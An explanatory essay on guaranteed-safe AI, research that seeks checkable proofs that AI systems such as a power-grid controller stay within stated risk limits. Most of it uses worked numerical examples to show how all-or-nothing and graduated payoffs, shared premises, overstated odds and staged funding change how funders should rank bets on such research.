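# All-or-nothing and graduated payoffs in bets on guaranteed-safe AI

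## Guaranteed-safe AI and the two ways a bet on it can pay

Guaranteed-safe AI is research that aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees that other people can check. It takes its standard from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where a builder must show that the chance of a dangerous failure stays below a stated limit. Current methods cannot support such a guarantee for the most capable general-purpose systems, and nobody knows whether the most ambitious version of the research can succeed, so funding it is a bet. The payoff might come only if the whole programme succeeds, or it might grow a little with each partial advance. Two funders who agree about the average payoff can still rank the bet differently.

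### The three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), the source of the term, defines an AI system as guaranteed safe when it comes with a quantitative guarantee that rests on three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier checks, with a proof or a probability bound, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The specification should also reflect society's view of acceptable risk, and the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and be cautious where possible.

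Formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets a stated specification, is much older than this research. Engineers can often apply it to a program's inputs and outputs alone, but proofs about physical harm must also account for the world outside the program. A proof that a controller never sends a forbidden command does not show that nobody will lose power, because that also depends on the weather, demand and the state of the equipment. A world model lets a proof cover outcomes such as power loss.

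Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing cannot provide the same assurance as a proof. Testing can reveal failures, but it cannot rule out failures that the testers missed. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for several months, but users bypassed its safety measures within a day of its release. A proof covers every situation that the world model describes, including those no tester thought of. Developers can even use a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret, as long as the verifier can establish that its outputs meet the specification.

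### An example: a controller for a power grid

Suppose a neural network controls when a region's batteries charge and how hard its power stations run. The world model would be a set of equations for the flow of power through the lines, with probabilities for demand, weather and equipment failure. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, mentions requirements that engineers could turn into a specification, such as never letting the voltage drop below a set level. In this example, the specification is that the chance of a blackout in any year stays below 1 in 10,000, which he cites as a common limit for dangerous failures in nuclear plants. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller keeps to this limit, and a separate proof-checker verifies any proof it finds before anyone switches the controller on.

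Someone has to choose the number, and its wording matters. *The Electricity Capacity Regulations 2014* set a reliability standard for Great Britain of 3 hours of expected loss of load a year, when supply falls short of demand. Because this is a long-run average, a three-hour shortfall every year meets it, and so does a thirty-hour shortfall every tenth year. A controller could therefore meet the standard and still allow a rare disaster. The Panel of Technical Experts (2026), which reviews the grid operator's advice on capacity, observes that the operator and ministers have in practice aimed for more security than the standard demands. A verifier cannot determine whether the standard or this stricter target is right.

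Whatever the target, the guarantee holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how much this weakens the guarantee. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each time step, a controller that provably satisfies its specification over n steps will satisfy it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the grid model's chance of error is one in a million per hour, then over the 8,760 hours in a year even a flawless proof supports only about 99.1 per cent confidence. The missing 0.9 per cent is nearly ninety times the 1-in-10,000 limit. A wrong model may not cause a blackout, but it removes the assurance that there won't be one. To stay within the limit, the modellers would have to get the chance of error below about one in 88 million per hour, and that leaves no allowance for risk within the model itself. This is why Dalrymple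 wants operators to keep checking, while the controller runs, that the grid still behaves as the model assumes.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, is backing this approach with £59m through its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple led the programme at its launch. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme narrowed its focus in May 2026 to formal verification tools and their use in cybersecurity.

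None of the components is ready for a system of this kind. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents world models that predict well and can be formally analysed as a vision, though with encouraging early results. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that formal verification gives a complete guarantee under specified assumptions, but that current methods cannot give strong assurance about the behaviour of frontier systems, today's most capable AI systems. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan, Ammann (2026) doubts that anyone can find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable. She puts more hope in learned certificates, which are compact mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check.

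### What progress is worth, and how likely it is

The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. In a 2016 statement for the American funder Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky illustrated this with two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other would have a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented, and Karnofsky treated them as equally promising. They differ in their outcome distribution, the list of possible outcomes with the probability of each.

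A payoff curve contains no probabilities at all. It gives the value of each degree of technical progress, supposing that the research gets that far. An all-or-nothing payoff is a curve that stays near zero until full success and then jumps; a graduated payoff is a curve that rises with each partial advance. If p(x) is the probability that the work ends at degree of progress x, and v(x) is the value of having got there, then

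expected value = Σ p(x) · v(x).

The payoff curve is v, while the outcome distribution depends on both v and p. A grant mostly affects p, by making further progress more likely. The marginal value of a grant is the extra expected value from the next unit of money.

The original plan for ARIA's programme, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes graduated payoffs, with a large jump for full success. It proposed a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an AI system be deployed only with a checked proof that it stays within agreed risk limits. Dalrymple planned three demonstrations: a platform for models, specifications and proof-checking; AI systems trained so that a verifier can certify them; and a safeguarded system earning real money in a critical operation. He wrote that success in any one would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would open a path to safe transformative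 AI.

Bets with the same payoff curve can have very different odds. Suppose each of the three demonstrations has an even chance of success. If they are independent, the programme has an 87.5 per cent chance of at least one success and a 12.5 per cent chance of all three. If they all succeed or all fail together, both figures are 50 per cent. Some dependence seems likely, because the third demonstration was to use tools from the other two.

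Karnofsky's statement is chiefly about outcome distributions. In what he named hits-based giving, a funder backs many projects that will probably fail, expecting a few large successes to supply most of the value. He was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. He cited past philanthropy, such as the Rockefeller Foundation's support for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, but granted that survivorship bias might make such examples look too favorable. He also drew on venture capital and on philanthropists' freedom to back ideas they cannot justify to a wide audience. He did not claim to like risk for its own sake, but he thought that following expected value would often lead to long shots. The funder changed its name in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its newsletter, signed by Jeremy Klemin, still listed hits-based giving among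 the concepts essential to its grantmaking.

Whether partial success is worth having does not determine whether the bet is safe or a gamble. Suppose, for illustration, that a project can end in one of four ways: with nothing useful, with reusable tools, with one verified grid controller, or with the whole programme complete. On the graduated curve, these outcomes are worth 0, 1, 10 and 1,000 units. On the all-or-nothing curve, the complete programme is still worth 1,000 units, but the other outcomes are worth nothing. The four outcomes have probabilities of 40, 40, 18 and 2 per cent in the hard case, and 1, 1, 1 and 97 per cent in the easy case.

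| | Hard case: 2% chance of full success | Easy case: 97% chance of full success |
|---|---|---|
| **All-or-nothing payoff** | Expected value 20. The project yields nothing 98% of the time. | Expected value 970. The project yields nothing 3% of the time, so this is hardly a gamble. |
| **Graduated payoff** | Expected value 22.2. The project yields something 60% of the time, yet the 2% chance of full success supplies 90% of the expected value. | Expected value 970.1. The project yields something 99% of the time. |

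The graduated payoff in the hard case is the combination most likely to mislead. Its payoff rises at every step and the project produces something useful more often than not, but without the 2 per cent chance of full success, a funder would have little reason to pay for it. The word "fail" is also ambiguous here, because the project falls short of its full aim 98 per cent of the time, well inside the range Karnofsky had in mind, but leaves nothing behind only 40 per cent of the time.

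The share of the bet's expected value that comes from full success depends on how much intermediate outcomes are worth. If one verified grid controller were worth 200 units instead of 10, with the same probabilities, the expected value would rise to 56.4 and full success would supply only about 35 per cent of it. The payoff curve is graduated in both cases, so knowing that a curve is graduated is not enough to tell whether rare hits dominate the bet.

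### Forms of partial success

The most obvious partial success is a guarantee for a narrower domain. Dalrymple and colleagues describe applications ranging from translating computer code to stabilising the climate. They suggest that some modest ones could come early, such as a machine that provably nobody can log into without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. They expect these "quick partial successes" to be useful even if the most ambitious proposals prove infeasible. Ammann distinguishes the kinds of system a proof can cover from how close the verified product is to real use. Verification may start with an isolated lemma and advance to a component, a subsystem and finally a working system under attack. On the grid, engineers might verify the controller for one battery site long before they verify one for a whole region. A narrow domain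 can still be valuable. Dalrymple wanted his first demonstration in a field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

A project can also end with a weaker guarantee than it sought. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check, and they count only levels 8 to 10 as strong. At level 6, the verifier would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 8, it can also measure how much it has left uncovered when it stops, and at level 9, it gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure. World models and specifications are graded on separate scales, so a project might produce a rigorous proof about a simulator that nobody fully understands.

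Another way to weaken a guarantee is to shorten the period it covers. With the earlier one-in-a-million hourly chance of model error, a proof that covers one day has about a 1 in 42,000 risk of such an error. But an operator who renews the proof every morning faces the same yearly risk as before, unless monitoring catches the errors. Researchers disagree about how much anything less than the full guarantee is worth.

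Reusable tools are a less direct kind of partial success. Testing has to start again with each new AI system, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues expect that good specifications and scalable verification methods, once they exist, would make each further system much cheaper to verify. The tools can also outlast the project that funded them. Ammann expects the most consequential applications of ARIA's open-source toolkit to come from other people after the programme ends. If so, the value of the tools has its own outcome distribution, which could also be hit-dominated, with most toolkits going unused and one becoming a standard.

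Last, a failure can yield knowledge. Dalrymple paired each part of his plan with a sceptical claim: that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world, that verifiable systems could not compete economically, and that nobody would adopt them even if they were competitive. A serious attempt that failed would be evidence for the matching claim, and later funders could save their money or spend it on a different component. How much they learn depends on whether anyone can tell why the attempt failed. If a team cannot verify a grid controller because it modelled the grid poorly, the failure is weak evidence about whether verification can work.

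## How payoff shape changes the ranking for a funder of high-risk work

Suppose a funder can choose between two bets. Bet A pays 500 units of value with a probability of 2 per cent and otherwise pays nothing. Bet B pays 4, 10, 20 or 40 units, with probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. A is an all-or-nothing payoff at long odds, and B is a graduated payoff with a modest top. Both have an expected value of 10:

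A: 0.02 × 500 = 10

B: 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.15 × 20 + 0.05 × 40 = 10

A funder who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer A or B grants, however many it makes, since fifty of either kind produce 500 units on average. But fifty independent A grants have a 36 per cent chance of producing nothing, while fifty B grants will produce at least 200 units. Most funders would therefore have a preference, which would depend on what they count, how they treat risk, how far they trust the 2 per cent figure and whether they can stop halfway.

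### Counting only the best grant

Even under hits-based giving, a funder who adds up the results of all the grants is still indifferent between A and B, because A's average already counts the hit of 500 in full. A funder who counts only the best result prefers A. Counting this way makes sense if the grants are rival attempts at the same thing. If fifty teams each try to build a verifier for grid controllers, for example, operators may well adopt only the best one. With fifty independent A grants, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, so the best result averages about 318. The best of fifty B grants is nearly always 40, B's maximum, and averages about 38.

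A published model of hits-based giving gives the average value of the best grant when payoffs follow an exponential distribution, where small results are common and larger ones become steadily rarer, with no upper limit. If a single grant averages v, the best of n independent grants averages v × Hₙ, where Hₙ is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The nth grant adds v/n to this average because it has a 1-in-n chance of beating all the earlier ones, and when it does, it beats the best of them by v on average, however high that best is. With v = 10, the second grant adds 5 units and the fiftieth adds 0.2.

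The average value of the best grant depends heavily on the shape of the payoff:

| Independent grants | Bet A | Bet B | Exponential payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 14 | 15 |
| 10 | 91 | 27 | 29 |
| 50 | 318 | 38 | 45 |

The model also gives a rule for dividing money among several fields when the funder counts only the best result in each and adds those together. Another grant does the most good where v/n is highest, so the funder should direct grants there until v/n is equal across fields, which makes the number of grants in each field proportional to v. If single grants average 50, 30 and 20 units in three fields, a funder with 100 grants should make 50, 30 and 20 of them. A funder who added up every result would put all 100 into the first field.

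Counting only the best result hides any harm that the others do. Suppose each A grant also has a 2 per cent chance of doing 500 units of damage, perhaps because operators trust a faulty certificate. Its expected value falls to zero, yet the best of fifty grants still averages about 318. A commenter on *High-risk high-reward philanthropy*, a forum post that recommends venture-capital methods to donors, objects to the analogy because a limited-liability company generally does not have negative value for its shareholders, while a philanthropic project can leave the world worse off.

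### Grants that share a premise

The figure of 318 also assumes that the grants succeed or fail independently, and research strands often don't. Fifty projects on different physical systems might use different methods but all depend on someone being able to formally specify what counts as harm. If the sceptics are right that nobody can do this, all fifty fail in their main aim.

Suppose the shared premise has a 10 per cent chance of being true, and each A grant has a 20 per cent chance of success if it is true and no chance otherwise. Each of the fifty grants still has a 2 per cent chance overall, and their total still averages 500 units. But the best result now averages 50 units instead of 318, because the premise is false nine times out of ten and every grant then fails. The first ten grants bring that average to about 45, so the other forty add only about 5 units.

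If the funder instead splits the fifty grants evenly among five unrelated premises, each with the same odds, the best result averages about 187. For a funder who counts the best result, fifty projects on one premise are therefore much less diversified than they look. A more useful measure would be the number of separate premises that would have to be false for every project to fail.

### How skewed research returns are

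How closely real research resembles A or B is partly an empirical question. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, examined eight data sets on the returns from inventions and innovations by private firms and universities. In every set, the top 10 per cent of projects captured between 48 and 93 per cent of the total returns.

In a large number of grants like the invented bet B, the top 10 per cent would supply 30 per cent of the value. They would supply 33 per cent with exponential payoffs and all of it with the invented bet A. All eight data sets are therefore more skewed than both B and the exponential model, so that model probably understates how much a funder gains from further independent attempts.

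Scherer and Harhoff conclude that nobody should condemn a technology programme merely because many of its projects fail, and that it often takes many projects to be fairly confident of a notable success. They also warn that outcomes still vary a good deal even in large portfolios. With bet A, the risk shrinks so slowly that a funder would need 149 independent grants to bring the chance of total failure down to 5 per cent or less.

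This evidence doesn't show that guaranteed-safe AI is like bet A. The data concern inventions by firms and universities, and research on safety guarantees may behave differently. We also can't infer the payoff curve of any one project from skew across many. For example, in the earlier hard case with a graduated payoff, the top 10 per cent of projects would supply 94 per cent of the value, about as much as in the most extreme of the eight data sets.

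Direct evidence about philanthropy is harder to find. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, another forum post, proposed comparing the biggest successes of large foundations with their total spending. Its author dropped the plan in August 2017 because most foundations had no public digital record of their grants. The post also raised the possibility that funders are bad at selecting projects. Hits-based giving would then amount to random giving, and the average project in a field with spectacular hits may still be worse than a well-tested charity.

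### Aversion to making no difference

Many people would avoid A because it will probably achieve nothing. Economists usually represent this kind of risk aversion with a utility function, such as the square root, in which each extra unit of value counts for less than the one before. A funder who maximises the average square root of the payoff scores A at 0.02 × √500, or about 0.45, and B at about 2.94. This funder values A the same as a guaranteed 0.2 units and B the same as a guaranteed 8.6 units.

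The result depends on what goes under the square root, which here was the payoff of one grant. Suppose the funder instead takes the square root of all the good in the world, which stands at 10,000 units before the grant. A is then worth as much as 9.88 units for certain, and B as much as 10.00, so the funder is almost indifferent again. A single grant is usually small beside everything else that matters, so a funder who is averse to risk in the state of the world has very little reason to choose B, whereas one who is averse to risk in their own contribution has an overwhelming reason to.

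Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, call this second attitude difference-making risk aversion. They argue that it conflicts with benevolence, which they take to be a desire that the world should be better. In a version of one of their examples, a coin toss will leave the world worth 10 units on heads and nothing on tails if the funder does nothing. One project adds 10 units either way. Another adds nothing on heads and 35 on tails. The first leaves the world with even chances of 20 or 10, and the second with even chances of 10 or 35. Anyone who cares only about the state of the world should choose the second project, because its worse result is no worse and its better result is better. A funder who takes the square root of their own contribution chooses the first, with a score of 3.16 against 2.96. The same choice follows whenever the larger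 addition is below 40. (A footnote in the paper puts the limit at 22.5, but its stated payoffs give 40.)

Their other main argument concerns several people choosing at once. Two donors each choose between a safe project, which saves two lives but does slight harm, and a risky one, which saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that exactly one will work. Two donors who dislike making no difference will both choose safe projects, which together save four lives but do slight harm. If both had chosen risky projects, they would have saved four lives for certain and done no harm. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat.

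The loss looks much worse with bet A. Suppose fifty funders each back a different approach to the same problem, and exactly one approach will work, but nobody knows which. Each funder then faces bet A. If they each value their own contribution by its square root, they would all prefer a certain quarter of a unit, since √0.25 is 0.5 and A scores only 0.45. If all fifty choose that way, the world gains 12.5 units instead of a guaranteed 500.

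Funders who maximise expected value avoid this problem if they share values and probabilities. They then agree on the value of every combination of choices, so none of them can do better by departing from the best one. They may still choose badly if they misjudge what the others will do, as two people who both want to meet for lunch can miss each other.

This is a good case against judging each grant by the funder's own fear of failure, but it doesn't prove that funders must be risk-neutral. The escape also works for people who share an aversion to risk in the overall state of the world. Greaves and colleagues leave room for that attitude and say it can count for or against work on catastrophic risks. It need not favour B, because if success in A means averting a catastrophe, A delivers its benefit when things would otherwise be at their worst, much as insurance does.

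The desire to have achieved something is understandable, and the paper considers whether a wish for a meaningful life could justify it. It finds this doubtful, at least for donors who wanted to find that meaning in benevolence. An institution may have a more practical reason, since a funder with nothing to show after fifty grants might lose its budget and be unable to make later grants. That possible loss belongs in the expected value of A, and counting it again as a dislike of risk would be a mistake.

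### Overstated odds

The 2 per cent has so far been treated as a fact, but in practice it is somebody's estimate, and A's average depends on it completely. If the true chance is one-fifth as large, A's average falls from 10 to 2. Suppose B's evaluators overestimate the chance of its top outcome by the same factor, so that the chance of 40 units is 1 per cent instead of 5, and the lost probability moves to the lowest outcome. B still averages about 8.6, so even a funder with no aversion to risk should now prefer B by a wide margin.

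An error in the other direction would help A, so this matters only if overstatement is more likely. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Even evaluators without this bias can produce an overstatement. Suppose nine proposals each have a true chance of 0.4 per cent. The evaluators put one at 2 per cent and the other eight at 0.2 per cent, so their average estimate is correct. The funder picks the proposal rated at 2 per cent, believing it to be bet A, and so overstates its chance fivefold.

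Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their simplest illustration, three options all have a true value of zero, and the estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. When they are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, according to a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), rather than the 0.22 first reported. At that spacing, the highest estimate belongs to the best option 73 per cent of the time.

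The effect is stronger for speculative options. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a funder choosing among fifteen well-evidenced projects and fifteen speculative ones. The true values had the same distribution in both groups, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 for the well-evidenced projects and 200 for the speculative ones. A speculative project had the highest estimate in 93 per cent of ten thousand runs. A funder who chose the best-looking well-evidenced project saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the best-looking project overall.

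The remedy, which comes from Smith and Winkler, is to pull each estimate towards what one would have guessed beforehand:

adjusted value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, α is 0.8 for the well-evidenced projects and 0.2 for the speculative ones. With a prior guess of zero, a speculative project needs an estimate four times as high as a well-evidenced project's to rank equally. After this adjustment, the funder chose a well-evidenced project 90 per cent of the time and did better on average than with any other strategy.

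This is not a general case against long shots, because the simulation gave both groups equally spread true values, which a believer in hits would deny. If the speculative projects' true values were also four times as spread out, α would be 0.8 for both groups and the penalty would disappear. titotal notes that a long tail of outstanding projects weakens the curse, while a long tail of errors strengthens it. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse and wrong-way reductions* worries about comparisons across fields, since the value of AI safety research is far more uncertain than the short-term benefits of cash transfers. The worry seems fair, but to work out the size of the discount, a funder would also need to know how much the true values vary, and nobody observes those directly.

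A funder also can't learn quickly from experience whether an estimate of A's chance of success is right. Fifty failures in a row have a probability of 36 per cent if that chance is 2 per cent, and 82 per cent if it is 0.4 per cent, so they favour the lower figure by only a little over two to one. Every B grant, by contrast, returns a result that helps the funder check the estimate for B.

Some funders dislike unknown odds even when they don't suspect that the estimate is too high. Greaves and colleagues show that this attitude can also lead to collective defeat when people apply it to their own contributions. For example, two donors might bet on the colour of a single ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions, one on red and the other on black. Each faces unknown odds, but exactly one of them is certain to win. If both switch to an urn with known odds and a slightly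 smaller prize, together they are certain to do less good. Shrinking an overstated estimate is different because it changes the funder's beliefs about the project without changing their attitude to risk.

### The option to stop

Bet A looks worst when the funder must pay the full cost in advance. If the project costs 20 units and its expected value is 10, its net value is −10, so a risk-neutral funder should not fund it.

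Now divide the work into two stages. The first costs 4 units and exposes 80 per cent of the projects that would have failed, without stopping any that would have succeeded. The funder pays the remaining 16 units only if the project survives. That happens with probability 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2, or 21.6 per cent, so:

net value = 10 − 4 − 0.216 × 16 ≈ +2.5

The funder has avoided paying for most of the failures, but the research is no more likely to succeed than before. Projects that pass the first stage have about a 9 per cent chance of success, so the second stage is worth 46 units on average and costs 16.

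The same option adds much less value to B. At a cost of 20, B also has a net value of −10. Suppose B's first stage, unlike A's, reveals the final payoff exactly. The funder would continue only for a payoff of 20 or 40, since the others are worth less than the 16 units still to pay. B's net value rises to −2.2, which is still too low to justify starting the project. With an equally perfect first stage, A would have a net value of about +5.7. The right to stop is most valuable when the possible outcomes lie far apart, so a funder who works in stages can reasonably take on long shots that would not be worth funding as single commitments.

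But A would lose money again if the first-stage screen exposed fewer than about 64 per cent of the failures, or if it wrongly ended more than about a quarter of the projects that would have succeeded. The second mistake is easy to make with research whose early results look unimpressive. The funder must also stop when the result is bad, which is hard once a team has hired staff and people have grown attached to the project.

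A funder can use early results to screen projects with all-or-nothing payoffs as well as graduated ones, because a result can predict success even if it is worthless in itself. A proof about a toy power network with three nodes would not prevent any blackouts, but if a team cannot produce one, the funder learns something about the team's chances with a regional network. Conversely, a project may produce useful software at every step and reveal almost nothing about whether the full guarantee is possible.

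Being able to stop also reduces what a funder loses if a shared premise is false. The fifty A grants discussed earlier share a premise that has a 10 per cent chance of being true. If the funder makes ten of them first and all ten fail, that chance drops to about 1.2 per cent, and the value of the next grant falls from 10 units to about 1.2. A funder who made the grants in turn could use the money for the other forty to try a different premise, while one who had committed to all fifty at the start would have to keep paying for them.

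## How payoff shape changes the value of the next pound

The bets in the last section each had a fixed price. Most funders instead add to work that others already fund, so their gift moves the total from, say, £59m to £60m. For them, the relevant quantity is marginal value, the slope of expected value against total funding at the current total, because whatever the earlier money bought will be there whether or not they give.

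The value of the next pound depends on the shape of the payoff, how much progress money buys, and how sure anyone is about that. Even with an all-or-nothing payoff, the next pound can therefore be worth about the same over a wide range of funding.

### Two bets at different totals

Suppose, using invented figures, that an all-or-nothing bet has a 10 per cent chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, success is worth 1,000 units and requires a total spend anywhere from £50m to £250m, with every amount in that range equally likely. A graduated bet with £x million of funding is worth 40·ln(1 + x/20) units, so its value rises quickly at first and then more slowly.

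all-or-nothing: expected value = 0.5 · (x − 50), for x from 50 to 250

graduated: expected value = 40 · ln(1 + x/20), with slope 40 / (20 + x)

Between £50m and £250m, each £1m has an expected value of 0.5. This is the product of the 1-in-10 chance that the project is feasible, the 1-in-200 chance that a given £1m completes it if it is feasible, and the value of success, which is 1,000. Below £50m the next £1m cannot complete the project, and above £250m a feasible project is already complete.

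| Total already given to each bet | Next £1m to the all-or-nothing bet | Next £1m to the graduated bet |
|---|---|---|
| £20m | 0 | 1.0 |
| £59m | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| £150m | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| £250m | 0 | 0.15 |

The ranking changes twice as the totals rise, although the bets themselves stay the same. It does so for a funder with no aversion to risk who counts every result, so neither of the attitudes in the last section is needed to explain it. (The £59m matches the size of ARIA's programme, but nothing else in the example comes from there.)

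Average returns would badly mislead this funder about the value of the next £1m. At £59m, the graduated bet has produced 0.93 units per £1m and the all-or-nothing bet 0.08 in expectation, a ratio of about twelve to one, but the next £1m is worth the same in either.

The all-or-nothing bet has a steady slope only because the cost is uncertain. If everyone knew that a feasible project needed exactly £150m, the £1m that took the total to £150m would add 100 units and every other £1m would add nothing.

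The 0.5 at £150m is an average calculated before the work starts. A donor who arrives after £150m has been spent can see whether the project has already succeeded. If it hasn't, the chance that it is feasible has dropped from 10 to about 5.3 per cent. But the remaining range of possible costs has also halved, so the next £1m adds 0.53 units, slightly more than the average. A long run of spending without success therefore does not by itself show that the next pound is wasted. It would be stronger evidence if the cost were more likely to lie near the bottom of the range.

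### What other funders will do

The value of the next pound depends on the total the project eventually reaches. Suppose the all-or-nothing bet has £20m today, and a government has an even chance of later adding £100m. If the government adds the money, an extra £1m raises the final total from £120m to £121m and adds 0.5 units. If it doesn't, the extra £1m adds nothing. The extra £1m is therefore worth 0.25 units on average, even though the slope at today's total is zero.

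Other funders can also offset the effect of a gift. If a foundation has decided to bring a project up to £80m and no further, a £1m gift from another donor saves the foundation £1m. The project ends with the same total, and the donor has in effect funded whatever the foundation does with that £1m instead.

The value of the next pound also depends on when a research group learns it is coming. A group that knows it will receive £10m can hire a team for five years and attempt something difficult. If the same £10m arrives as a hundred unexpected gifts of £100,000, each will probably fund the next item on the group's existing list, which is usually less valuable than the items above it. Small donors may therefore see diminishing returns in an organisation that could make much better use of a large commitment.

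### A donor of £1m and a donor of £191m

With £59m already in each bet, a donor of £1m has no reason to prefer either. A donor with £191m can take one of them all the way to £250m, and for that donor the choice is lopsided:

all-or-nothing: 0.5 × 191 = 95.5

graduated: 40 · ln(270 / 79) ≈ 49.2

The graduated bet has diminishing returns, so the last £1m of the large gift adds only 0.15 units, while every £1m in the all-or-nothing bet adds 0.5. The two donors have the same beliefs and goal and differ only in how much they give. The large donor would also get some money back if the work succeeded early, but success is unlikely, so the expected amount is only about £9m.

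At £20m, the two donors should choose differently. The small donor should choose the graduated bet, which adds 1.0 unit, while the all-or-nothing bet adds nothing. A donor with £230m who had to choose one bet would gain 100 units from the all-or-nothing bet and about 76 from the graduated one. That donor would do better still by putting £40m into the graduated bet and £190m into the all-or-nothing one, for a gain of about 108 units. The advice to "look at the margin" is sound for both donors only if the margin covers the whole gift.

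### Parts that must all work

The slope can also be low because a project has several parts and the others are weak. The standard model of this comes from Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, which takes its name from the component whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. A firm's product requires n tasks. Each worker's skill q is the share of the product's maximum value that survives that worker's task, on average. Expected output is then

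E(y) = kᵅ · (q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ) · n · B,

where k is capital, the exponent α governs how much extra capital helps, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital and no mistakes. Skills multiply, and a firm cannot make up for quality with quantity, as two mediocre chefs do not make one good one.

A skill of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins the product one time in twenty, or one who always leaves it with 95 per cent of its value. Multiplying skills can therefore represent either all-or-nothing failure or a gradual loss of value. For a funder who cares about expected value, the payoff has the same slope in both cases.

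Kremer wrote about firms and wages, but the arithmetic carries over to research. Suppose a project has three parts, all of which must work, and each independently has a 0.3 chance. The project achieves 0.3³, or 0.027, of its full value on average. Raising one part to 0.4 has very different effects depending on the rest:

| Situation | Share of full value added by raising one part from 0.3 to 0.4 |
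|---|---|
| All three must work, and the others stand at 0.3 | 0.009 |
| All three must work, and the others stand at 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Each part pays a third of the value separately | 0.033 |

When all three parts must work, the same improvement to one part is worth nine times as much once the other two are good. It is worth less than it would be if each part paid separately until the product of the other two parts' chances of working passes one-third, or about 0.58 each if they are equal. Above that threshold, the donor gains more from the improvement when all three parts must work.

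Guaranteed-safe AI fits this model to the extent that only the full guarantee counts. A proof about a grid controller protects no one if the world model omits a common kind of equipment failure, or if the specification permits a blackout that nobody would accept. A correct world model and specification also protect no one if the verifier cannot check the controller against them. A grant that lifts the verifier from 0.3 to 0.4 adds very little if the other two components are also at 0.3, but it is one of the best available if other people have already brought them to 0.9.

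Suppose instead that three donors in turn each raise a different component from 0.3 to 0.9. The first adds 0.054 of the full value, the second 0.162 and the third 0.486, although their work is equally hard and equally necessary. A funder who judges grants by their immediate effect will therefore tend to wait until others have improved the other components.

When the components are uneven, the same improvement adds the most when made to the weakest one. With the verifier at 0.3 and the others at 0.9, raising the verifier by 0.1 adds 0.081, while raising the world model by 0.1 adds only 0.027. But the weakest component may cost more to improve, and it may be weak because nobody knows how to improve it. Funders would have to compare the cost of each 0.1, which is mostly guesswork for world models and specifications.

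In this model, funders also get more by concentrating their money on one project. Kremer shows that firms with good workers in every other job will bid the most for a good worker in the last one, so skilled workers end up together. Suppose funders want guarantees for grid controllers and for DNA synthesisers, each needing three components, and can afford to raise three of the six components to 0.9, leaving the rest at 0.3. If they raise all three grid components, the two projects together yield 0.756 of one project's full value. If they raise two in one project and one in the other, the projects yield 0.324. This assumes that the projects can't share components, and a verifier that worked for both would weaken the case for concentration.

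In some production processes, workers can spot a mistake before more work goes into the item. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where the master painted the face and hands only if his assistants' work was acceptable. Research often allows the same check, and a team that can choose the order of work lowers its expected costs by attempting the least certain part first. Suppose each of three components costs £20m and their chances of success are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Starting with the weakest and stopping at the first failure costs £31.4m on average, whereas leaving it until last costs £54.2m. The chance that all three succeed is 24.3 per cent either way. In practice the choice of order is not entirely free, since a verifier needs some model and specification to work on, but a team can test the verifier on toy versions of these.

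One assumption behind these numbers is that the parts succeed or fail independently, as the workers do in Kremer's model. At the opposite extreme, a single source of difficulty decides whether all three work, so the chance that everything works equals the chance that the weakest part works. Three parts that each have a 0.3 chance of working then have a joint chance of 0.3 instead of 0.027, but improving only one of them does not raise the joint chance.

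The other assumption is that a component has no value without the rest. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of the full value comes from the components separately, in equal shares, and 90 per cent requires all three. With every component at 0.3, raising one by 0.1 now adds 0.0114, and 29 per cent of that comes from the component's separate value. With the other two at 0.9, that share is only about 4 per cent. Early in a programme, a modest market for standalone verifiers could therefore account for a large part of the next grant's value, even if almost all of the hoped-for value lies in the complete guarantee.

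### When the steepest slope is the wrong guide

A natural rule for many small donors, or for one donor donating in small steps, is to give each pound to the project where it currently adds the most value. This rule produces the best total if each extra pound given to a project adds less value than the one before, because each project's most valuable pounds then come first.

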